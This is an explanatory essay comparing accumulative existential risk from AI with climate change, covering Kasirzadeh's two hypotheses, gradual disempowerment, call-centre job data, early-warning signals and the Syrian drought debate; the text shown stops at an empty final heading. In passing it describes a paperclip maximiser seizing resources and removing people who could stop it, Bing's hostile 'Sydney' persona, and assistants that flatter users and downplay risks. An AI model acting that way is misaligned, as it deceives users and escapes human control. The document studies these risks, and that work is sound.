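# Climate change as a model for accumulative existential risk from AI

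## What the comparison between AI and climate change claims

The comparison between artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change concerns how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Most early writing on that danger describes one large, abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. Climate change, by contrast, results from the combined emissions of many car journeys and power stations, none of which changes the climate alone, and it can outlast the people who caused it. Some researchers suspect that AI could also do its worst damage this way, through many disruptions that each look tolerable on their own.

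### Two pathways

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses. The first, the decisive hypothesis, holds that existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently cripple its potential. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Someone gives a superintelligent system the harmless-looking goal of making paperclips. Because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch, the system seizes the world's resources and removes the people who might stop it. The process has a single cause, and nothing within it slows it down.

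On the accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. No single AI system has to be superintelligent or capable of ending civilisation for this to happen.

Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads along the links between systems, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Feedback then enlarges the disturbance, as when one system's error becomes another's input, or when surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance. Eventually the whole system may reach a tipping point, beyond which it moves to a different state, often abruptly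 or irreversibly.

A thought experiment set in 2040 combines these steps. Kasirzadeh calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, synthetic media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through networked refrigerators and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they read, governments absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The figures are invented for the story and are not forecasts. The scenario is meant to show how a weakened society could collapse after a blackout that a sturdier one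 might have survived.

The last step is the hardest to believe, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but poor evidence that the world cannot recover from them, since most of what it disrupted came back. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that adopts the distinction between decisive and accumulative pathways, cites earlier work that gives an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation an extremely low probability.

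Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account only ever makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. The objection slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's theory. Her graph of the accumulative pathway zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she writes of a diminishing capacity for self-correction, which presupposes that society has some. But the objection has force against the 2040 story, where the main remedy anyone attempts, a universal basic income, fails for lack of political will and corporate taxes.

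### The greenhouse-gas comparison

Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative view as "structurally akin" to the rise in greenhouse gases. Each emission seems minor, but together emissions lead to large and potentially irreversible changes in the climate. In both cases, many contributors each have a small effect, and nobody chose the total. The comparison does not require climate change to be an existential risk itself. Whether it is one is disputed, most visibly over the 2022 paper *Climate Endgame*.

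She draws the same comparison with the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger of war. This example fits a little awkwardly with a passage she cites in a footnote, from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change. Ord writes that nuclear weapons came from an unpredictable scientific breakthrough and carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while climate change came from centuries of scaling up old technologies and is gradual and delayed. Some level of climate catastrophe is certain, he writes, and the main question is how bad it will be. He adds that a handful of powerful actors control nuclear weapons, whereas warming is the sum of "small effects from the choices of everyone in the world".

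Kasirzadeh uses the nuclear case as an example of gradual accumulation, while Ord uses it as an example of a sudden event. Both can be right, because arsenals grow slowly but wars start quickly. The accumulative hypothesis likewise describes a slow build-up that ends in a trigger. However, Ord's passage does not endorse that hypothesis. Elsewhere Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and the passage is not about AI, as Kasirzadeh says.

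When every contribution to a risk is small, nobody has much reason to stop at any particular one. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, applies this point to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should not choose policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. A regulator who considers a single AI deployment will probably allow it, since it adds very little risk and brings real benefits, but one who considers all deployments together would probably hold back. The principle does not specify whether to assess deployments separately or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will do the latter, given how short-sighted they have been about the climate.

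Company safety policies can have the same gap. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023. The policy defined a catastrophic event as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes. Each model in a family could stay below that threshold even if together they exceeded it.

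The comparison with greenhouse gases so far lacks numbers. Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" but leaves their values to later work, and the time axis of her graph has no units. Her conclusion leaves open how to tell when disruptions have become critical, how to map the causal chains, and how to quantify risks that amplify one another. She recommends computer simulation as the next step. Until someone does this work, the accumulative hypothesis describes how events could unfold, without estimating how likely they are or how far along they might be.

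### From emissions to losses

Climate scientists can tell how far climate change has progressed because they can measure most of the causal chain from emissions to disasters.

The comparison starts with the carbon dioxide (CO2) released by burning coal, oil and gas. The amount released each year is a flow, and the amount that has accumulated in the air is a stock. The standard analogy is a bathtub, where the water level changes by what comes in through the tap minus what leaves through the drain. Plants, soils and oceans are the drain, and they remove only part of what people add. A country that cuts its emissions by a tenth is therefore still filling the tub, but more slowly. The concentration of CO2 has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420.

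A higher concentration of CO2 leads to warming because the gas absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. Most of the extra heat goes into the oceans, which warm slowly, so part of the warming comes long after the emissions. Warming leads to impacts such as higher seas, hotter heatwaves and heavier rain. These impacts cause losses when they reach people, homes and crops.

That final link is the least physical of them. The same storm can kill thousands of people in one country and hardly anyone in another, so climate researchers, among them the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that assesses climate science), divide a risk into four parts:

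- **Hazard:** the damaging event.
- **Exposure:** who or what is in its way.
- **Vulnerability:** how easily it hurts them.
- **Response:** what people do about it.

When a cyclone heads for a river delta, the hazard is the wind and the surge of seawater. Exposure depends on how many people live on low ground, and vulnerability on whether their houses are solid and whether they have savings to rebuild with. Response covers warnings and evacuation, but it can also add to the risk, as when a new sea wall encourages people to build behind it. The risk can grow even if the storms stay the same, because the towns grow. The division also separates mitigation policies, which reduce a hazard at its source, for instance by cutting emissions, from adaptation policies, which reduce the damage from the hazard that remains.

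*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead divides AI risks into a sequence of hazard, event and consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human workers, and the consequence is that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Because general capability is what people want from AI, the paper places much of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met, which in climate terms is an argument for adaptation.

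The sequence does not separate out vulnerability or response, and the accumulative hypothesis depends on both. In the 2040 story, the cyberattack is the hazard, years of manipulation and unemployment have made society more vulnerable to it, and distrust has weakened the response. AI contributes to all three, which makes it harder to say what corresponds to an emission.

### Other versions of the comparison

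People who compare AI with climate change don't all mean the same thing. Kembery (2024), in the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects smaller and cheaper models to spread, many of them free to download, and finds climate change a closer metaphor for that world than the nuclear bomb. In both cases, self-interested actors make separate choices, the effects compound, and risk enters gradually before sudden shifts require global action. The nuclear comparison suits an industry in which only a few companies with enormous data centres can build powerful models, because the bomb is a centralised and vastly expensive project, and a country either has the weapon or it doesn't.

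In Kembery's version, access to dangerous capabilities builds up, while in Kasirzadeh's it is damage to institutions, markets and trust. Strict control over who may obtain powerful models would address much of Kembery's concern but leave much of Kasirzadeh's unaddressed, since a few well-guarded systems could still displace workers or monitor citizens.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for harm that develops through repeated conversations between a user and an AI system, and presents this as a different kind of risk from existential risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is about existential risk and cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, but the process it describes, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, does not require a final shock.

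Nuclear winter and financial crises have also been proposed as models. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, keeps the comparison with nuclear weapons but replaces nuclear war with nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow one. It argues that picturing the threat as a sudden strike encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Vredenburgh uses the financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Banks run down their reserves over decades, but a bank in trouble can borrow from the others, so for a long time there are no failures to prompt stricter rules. Then a shock arrives that the system can no longer absorb. This fits the accumulative hypothesis better than greenhouse gases do in one respect, because it includes both the loss of resilience and the trigger. Climate change has a different advantage as a model,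 since it is a worldwide problem with decades of measurement and negotiation behind it.

Several authors want to apply the experience of governing climate change to AI. Grey and Segerie see the same difficulties in both fields: global coordination, long-term risks, and a conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on climate change and public health for principles on when and how to regulate under deep uncertainty. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, offers more practical advice, recommending building organisations and patiently cultivating relationships with people in power.

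### How to test the comparison

The comparison between AI and climate change has so many versions that it is hard to accept or reject as a whole. It is more useful to take one climate concept or policy at a time, identify the feature of climate change that makes it work, and check whether AI has that feature. Listing general similarities and differences would settle very little.

Grey and Segerie come close to this method when they discuss the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They trace its success to a clear scientific consensus, the existence of alternative technologies, and financial help that made joining attractive to developing countries. Each condition suggests a specific question about AI, such as whether a dangerous capability has a safe substitute. These questions can be answered, unlike the general question of whether AI is like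 the ozone layer.

Finding that a climate policy would not work for AI is also useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology, defends such analogies partly because they show what won't work for AI. If a climate policy depends on something AI lacks, governments learn what they would have to replace before copying it.

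Three differences between AI and climate change seem likely to cause problems for the comparison. First, Grey and Segerie already warn that AI development moves faster than the problems climate governance was built for. Second, unlike the atmosphere, people who use AI, and perhaps AI systems themselves, can adjust to efforts to stop them. Third, AI may have no single measurable driver comparable to CO2, although training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a candidate.

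## How sea-level rise builds up before it is seen

Sea-level rise is the clearest example of slow-onset harm, which builds up over years or decades. Most of the rise that today's emissions cause will come after the people responsible have died. If AI can cause a catastrophe by accumulation, at least some of its harms should also keep growing while each year's increase looks small.

### Why the sea keeps rising

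Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the sea. Both processes lag far behind the air temperature. The ocean's surface warms within years, but heat takes centuries to mix into the deep water, which keeps expanding as it warms. Ice sheets several kilometres thick respond even more slowly. If warming stopped tomorrow, most of the rise would still be to come. Climate scientists call this committed change, meaning change that has yet to happen but that past emissions have made almost unavoidable.

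The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects a likely sea-level rise by 2100 of 0.28 to 0.55 metres above the 1995–2014 level if emissions fall very fast, and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they stay very high. It cannot rule out almost 2 metres, because the behaviour of ice sheets is so uncertain. Over the next 2,000 years, it expects a rise of 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5 °C (the stricter limit in the Paris Agreement), 2 to 6 metres at 2 °C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5 °C. It has low confidence in these long-range numbers, but the geological record also suggests a large long-term rise. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was very likely 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, the sea probably stood 5 to 10 metres higher than now.

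The choice between low and high emissions changes sea level by about 40 centimetres within this century and by 16 metres or more in the long run. Antarctica accounts for much of the later difference. *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025), a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, describes a study that combined ice-sheet models and checked them against past observations. Its projections barely differed between emissions scenarios before 2100 but diverged sharply afterwards. With very high emissions, Antarctic ice alone raised sea level by up to 6 metres by 2300. A government that judged its climate policy by local sea level would therefore learn very little until the century was nearly over.

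### Ice that may not grow back

People may not be able to reverse the slow loss of an ice sheet by removing its cause. *The long–term sea–level commitment from Antarctica* (Klose, Coulon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by up to 58 metres. The ice sheet's height helps keep it frozen, because air is colder higher up. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. To rebuild the sheet, snow would have to survive on the low, warm ground left behind, which takes a colder climate than the old ice needed to persist.

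Science News' *Global warming may lead to practically irreversible Antarctic melting* reports simulations in which Antarctica loses more than 70 per cent of its ice between 6 and 9 °C of warming, enough to eventually raise sea level by over 40 metres. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet would return to its modern extent only if the world cooled to at least 1 °C below its pre-industrial temperature, even though the ice was previously stable at a warmer temperature than that. Each degree of warming also causes more eventual sea-level rise as the world gets hotter, from 1.3 metres per degree up to 2 °C to about 10 metres per degree between 6 and 9 °C.

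West Antarctica is vulnerable at much lower temperatures, because much of its ice rests on rock below sea level, where warm seawater can reach it. As the edge of the ice retreats into deeper basins, thicker ice meets the water and flows out faster. A basin-by-basin study of the continent by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) and a partner institute found that some basins lose ice gradually as the temperature rises, while others have a tipping point. According to PIK's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), about 40 per cent of the ice in West Antarctica may already be heading for long-term loss at today's warming, and parts of East Antarctica could follow at 2 to 3 °C. ICCI's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026) estimates that the West Antarctic loss would raise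 sea level by roughly 2 metres.

Models of this kind calculate where the ice would end up if a given temperature lasted for thousands of years, so much of the ice might survive if the world crossed a threshold and cooled again soon enough. But people on the coast couldn't tell whether the threshold had been crossed, because a doomed ice sheet can look much like a stable one for decades.

### Disasters without a date

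Slow-onset events entered climate law in 2010, when the parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind all later climate agreements, met at Cancún and listed eight of them: sea-level rise, increasing temperatures, ocean acidification, glacial retreat, salinisation, land and forest degradation, loss of biodiversity and desertification. A technical paper published by the convention's secretariat in 2012 defines a slow-onset event as one that develops from small changes over many years, or from recurring events that become more frequent or more intense. A rapid-onset event, by contrast, may be over in days or hours.

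Disaster aid is suited to sudden disasters. After a cyclone, the government declares an emergency, officials count the damage, and donors pay to restore what was there before. But when a farmer's well water gets slightly saltier each year, no single event prompts a request for help, and restoring the farm makes little sense if it will be lost to the sea anyway. Insurance doesn't suit the farmer either, because insurers cover uncertain losses, and a premium for a near-certain loss costs about as much as the loss itself.

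When a storm surge finally floods the fields, aid arrives, but the storm is recorded as the cause, even if the old sea wall would have held had the water been 30 centimetres lower. The fund for loss and damage that governments agreed to create in 2022 also covers slow-onset events, so its board has to decide when a payment is due.

Incident reporting for AI similarly misses gradual harms. A regulator can require a company to report a data leak or a crash, but no company could report that school-leavers are finding fewer first jobs, because that change doesn't happen on a single date.

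### What makes a harm accumulate

The bathtub picture of a stock and its flows fits into one equation:

dS/dt = E − kS

S is the stock, E is the amount that flows in each year, and k is the yearly rate at which the stock drains away. If the tub starts empty, the stock after t years is S = (E/k)(1 − e^(−kt)). Suppose E is 10 units of harm a year and the inflow stops after 50 years.

| | Slow recovery (k = 0.01) | Fast recovery (k = 0.3) |
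|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10 | 9 |
| After 5 years | 49 | 26 |
| After 50 years | 393 | 33 |
| 10 years after the inflow stops | 356 | 2 |

Both tubs receive the same inflow, and in the first year they would be hard to tell apart. With fast recovery, the stock soon levels off at 33, because by then the drain removes 10 a year. With slow recovery, where only 1 per cent drains away a year, the stock reaches 393 after 50 years and is still rising towards 1,000.

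Halving the inflow in year 50 would bring the fast-draining stock down to about 17 within roughly ten years. The slow-draining stock would keep rising, because 5 a year would still come in and only about 4 would go out. Small harms accumulate only where recovery is slow, and in those cases reducing new harm can look like a failure for decades.

Carbon dioxide leaves the air at several different rates, so its decline does not follow a single exponential. Plants and the surface ocean absorb part of an emission within years, the deep ocean takes up more over centuries, and the rest stays in the air for many thousands of years. Land and ocean took up 59 per cent of human emissions between 1850 and 2019, but the IPCC expects that proportion to fall as cumulative emissions rise.

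### Which AI harms heal slowly

Much of the harm from AI failures ends quickly. A company can withdraw a faulty model within hours, and most fabricated videos lose their audience within weeks. Even if many such failures occurred each year, the number still causing harm at any one time would level off at a tolerable level, as in the right-hand column of the table. A list of AI incidents that grows longer every year is therefore weak evidence for the accumulative hypothesis, unless each incident has some lasting effect.

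Other harms hardly diminish once they have built up. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. Firms that expect AI to take over a task stop training people to do it, and rebuilding a skilled workforce takes years. Jedlička describes lock-in, where a choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else depends on it, and gives railway gauges as a historical example. Early decisions about the design, training data and rules of AI systems could persist in the same way, even if better options turn up later.

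A small case from 2023 shows how such a stock can form. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that a few lines of prompting were then enough to draw similar behaviour out of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was slight, but although Microsoft could change its chatbot, it could not remove the text about Sydney from the internet.

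### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, is about a much larger harm that might be permanent. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who could refuse an order. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. Nobody has ever lived in a society without this dependence, so its importance is easy to overlook.

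If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, the dependence weakens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry or an army faces similar pressure from its foreign rivals. Kulveit and his co-authors cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a partial precedent. These states need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

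One objection is that one part of society could correct another. For instance, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. The reply is that this only shifts the burden, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and companies could spend part of their growing profits on lobbying it. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in anything. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

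In this argument, AI adds to the inflow of harm into the bathtub and also narrows the drain, because it weakens strikes and elections, which are among the ways societies recover from bad decisions. The second effect can be more dangerous. If the drain rate k falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the stock of harm rises from 33 to 100 even if the harm added each year stays the same.

### A reply, and what the climate case adds to it

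The AI researcher Tom Davidson responds to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes. He accepts that wages may disappear, but not that people as a whole would lose economic power. By default, humans will own the data centres and the shares, and they can have AI invest the proceeds. If AI systems did somehow earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects this to end in an extreme concentration of wealth among a few people, which is bad but different from everyone losing control.

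Davidson also asks how the heads of the leading states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could lose power without noticing. If their AI systems were honest and did what they asked, the systems would warn them. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

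The point about ownership is good, and the paper's economic chapter does not really answer it. But ownership is a less secure source of influence than work. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while someone who lives on dividends needs a state that keeps enforcing their property rights. And if a few dozen people held all the power forever, everyone else might have lost their prospects just as permanently.

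Davidson's other main argument is that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He reasons that a takeover might leave no chance to react, but gradual disempowerment would unfold in the open, so people could study it as it happened and respond with the help of much better AI. Sea-level rise is a reason to doubt this, because the harm is slow and visible but largely committed by the time anyone sees much of it. Slowness helps only if people still have the means to respond when the delay ends. Davidson can answer that AI might help repair the harm it causes, whereas an ice sheet cannot. Kulveit and his co-authors would say that people would be losing the very means of responding. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about this, and neither has evidence that settles it.

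Davidson describes a version of the threat that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, around 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Warnings exist, but most people no longer want to hear them. People who refuse to hand over control keep a shrinking share of the economy.

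Jedlička's objection that societies organise against such changes applies here too. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance of this kind counters the build-up for as long as employers need the people who are resisting.

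### Call centres as a test

Call centres ought to show any effect of AI on jobs early, since chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

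The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then they have stalled or shrunk, while other office jobs have kept growing. The timing does not prove that AI is the cause, but employers openly plan to use it to cut costs. The operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

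What happens to the workers matters more for accumulation than how many there are. Revelio Labs found that, among those in middle-income countries who move to other work, 10.8 per cent reach technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. All of them count as recovered in terms of employment, although many are paid less than before and a good number have moved into occupations that AI may well reach next.

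Figures on people who leave jobs also exclude those who were never hired. A working paper from the International Labour Organization points out that in poorer countries, entry-level office jobs have been a way into secure work, especially for women and young people. If people can no longer get these jobs, those who lose out will not appear in the data as displaced.

The Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by J.C. Punongbayan, reports that outsourcing is still expanding in the Philippines, one of the industry's centres, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Sasha Rogelberg's Fortune article *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes fast growth in overseas call centres. These reports can be consistent with a global decline if companies are closing call centres in rich countries faster than they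 open them in Manila. The Philippine total also includes IT and back-office work. Punongbayan thinks the industry's difficulty is in entry-level openings, which matches the more worrying part of the Revelio data.

None of this comes close to confirming the disempowerment argument. A fall of 5 per cent in one occupation over nearly three years looks like ordinary mechanisation, which societies have absorbed many times. Rising wages would not refute the argument either, because *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. This makes the argument hard to test at an early stage. It would help to know whether society's ability to recover is weakening.

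### Early-warning signals

Climate scientists look for that kind of weakening by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. Recovery usually slows as the system approaches a tipping point. A marble at the bottom of a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If someone slowly flattens the bowl, the marble takes longer to return, and this slowing starts well before the marble can escape.

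The slowing shows up in ordinary fluctuations. Suppose a system returns to its normal state at a yearly rate λ. Its autocorrelation, the correlation between its condition now and its condition a time Δt later, is then exp(−λΔt). With one measurement a year and λ = 1, the autocorrelation is 0.37, so a bad year is a poor guide to the next one. If λ falls to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90, and a bad year is usually followed by another. The fluctuations also become larger, because their variance is proportional to 1/λ. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing where the threshold lies.

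The best-known application is to the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Fresh water from melting ice could weaken it and, past some threshold, shut it down. Niklas Boers reported in 2021 that several indirect records of the circulation showed signs that it was recovering more slowly from disturbances. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to estimate that a collapse would come around the middle of this century, most probably between 2025 and 2095.

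Other researchers doubt that the data can support a date. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so researchers have to infer its earlier strength from temperature or salinity. Early measurements are sparse, and how researchers fill the gaps can change the autocorrelation. When Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the record and the treatment of the gaps in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065. Boers, who had reported the warning signs three years earlier, was a co-author.

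*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests a treaty whose commitments would tighten when early-warning indicators are triggered. With an uncertainty range of six thousand years, governments would struggle to agree on whether an indicator had been triggered.

For AI, the main obstacle is the short record, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Even with perfect, continuous measurement over T years, the standard error of an estimate of λ is roughly √(2λ/T). To know λ to within half its value, researchers therefore need data covering about eight recovery times (one recovery time is 1/λ). If a market recovers from a disturbance in a month, they need eight months of data. If public trust takes ten years to recover from a scandal, they need 80 years of data, then a similar period again to show that recovery has slowed.

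Some useful data series go back that far, or nearly that far. Economists can trace the labour share of GDP for over a century, and American pollsters have asked about trust in government since 1958, though at first only every few years. The newer measures that Kulveit and his co-authors propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, have no comparable history. The method also assumes that the pressure on a system changes slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. AI could transform an occupation in less time than its workers need to recover from one round of layoffs.

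A more practical approach is to measure recovery directly after shocks with known dates. Researchers could record how long people who leave call centres this year take to regain their old pay, and compare them with people who leave in 2030. This would also take years, but fewer than eighty.

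## Threat multipliers and the Syrian drought

Analysts call climate change a threat multiplier because it can make other dangers more likely or worse, even when it doesn't cause a disaster itself. A drought, for example, rarely starts a war by itself, but it may make war more likely in a country that is already close to one. AI has a similar effect in Kasirzadeh's 2040 story, where years of manipulation and unemployment leave society unable to withstand a blackout.

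### Where the term comes from

The phrase "threat multiplier" became popular through a report by CNA (2007), an American non-profit organisation that analyses national security. CNA asked eleven retired generals and admirals how climate change could affect the United States over the next 30 to 40 years, roughly the time it takes to develop new military capabilities. The officers drew on their own experience and on what they heard from climate scientists, intelligence officials and business leaders. They concluded that climate change is a threat multiplier, likely to make already unstable parts of the world less stable.

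CNA expected harvests to shrink, clean water to run short and large numbers of people to move. It expected governments that were already barely coping to fail, which would help extremists and would-be dictators. CNA contrasted conventional threats, in which a single enemy acts at a particular time and place, with climate change, which could strain many countries at once for years.

The officers were writing for planners, who have to prepare before they have proof. Their chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, said that commanders who wait for complete certainty will see something bad happen on the battlefield. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to raise a sea wall around a naval base, but it sets no standard for deciding whether climate change contributed to a particular war. *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources* (Mogelgaard, 2014) reported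 that the same advisory board had moved on to calling climate change a "catalyst for conflict" by 2014. Many people thought by then that they had an example of such a conflict.

### The case for the drought

Syria's civil war grew out of protests in early 2011, soon after a severe drought in the north-east of the country. *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2015), the most influential account of the connection, argues that greenhouse gases made the drought more likely, that the drought drove farming families into the cities, and that their arrival added to the unrest.

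For the first step, the team used winter rainfall records from 25 weather stations across Syria and 14 other countries. They found a long-term decline that matched what climate models predict for the region. They then compared how often severe droughts would occur with and without that decline, and estimated that human influence had made a three-year drought as bad as the one in 2007–2010 two to three times more likely.

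The other two steps rested on much thinner evidence. Kelley's team wrote that crops had failed and that as many as 1.5 million people had left the countryside. The newcomers settled on the edges of cities that already suffered from unemployment, corruption and inequality. To link this migration to the uprising, the team relied on news reports and other secondary sources, including the words of one displaced farmer.

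### The rebuttal

Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) checked all three steps in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* and rejected each one. They had reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had said that climate change helped cause the war in Darfur, but researchers later found that the war had neither coincided with a drought nor directly followed one.

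The Syrian drought was real, but shorter and more local than many accounts suggested. The winter of 2007–08 was the driest on record in the north-east, where the town of Deir ez-Zor received 12 per cent of its normal rainfall. Two years later, the town's rainfall was close to average. Over the three winters of the drought, Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual, and Dara'a, the southern town where the mass protests began, had about its normal amount. Only five of Kelley's 25 stations showed a significant drying trend, even by a lenient statistical test. Most of the decline in rainfall came from one dry decade, 1999 to 2008, in a region where rainfall has always varied widely.

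This part of the rebuttal also relies on incomplete data, because Selby and his co-authors had to estimate about a fifth of the monthly readings from 2004 to 2012 at the two north-eastern stations they analysed. Neither side has a good rainfall record for the north-east, the region that matters most to the dispute.

Selby and colleagues have a stronger case on migration. The figure of 1.5 million people displaced came from one news report quoting a Syrian official, who had probably meant the number of people the drought affected. The most widely used official estimate was 40,000 to 60,000 families, or very roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Kelley's team had implied that displaced farmers made up around half of the growth of Syrian cities between 2003 and 2010. Selby and colleagues roughly calculated the share at 4 to 12 per cent. About 1.5 million Iraqi refugees had arrived in Syria in the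 same period.

The farmers had other reasons to leave. In May 2008 the government ended fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342 per cent overnight. A year later it ended fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200 to 450 per cent. A late frost also damaged the 2008 wheat crop. Farmers in Hasakah, the province most of the migrants came from, irrigated the great majority of their wheat, so higher fuel and fertiliser prices may have hurt them more than the lack of rain.

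On the last step, co-author Christiane Fröhlich interviewed 32 groups or individuals among Syrian refugees in Jordan, all of whom had worked in farming. She heard in only one interview that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early unrest. Others remembered that the migrants kept to their work and went home when the trouble began. In March 2011 local leaders in Dara'a gave the government a list of 13 demands, none of which concerned drought or migrants. The demands included political freedoms, the dismissal of the local security chief and cheaper fuel.

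Thirty-two interviews is a small sample. Migrants could also have added to the unrest without joining protests, for instance by lowering wages or raising rents. But this is a guess, and those who blamed the drought needed to provide evidence for it.

### The replies

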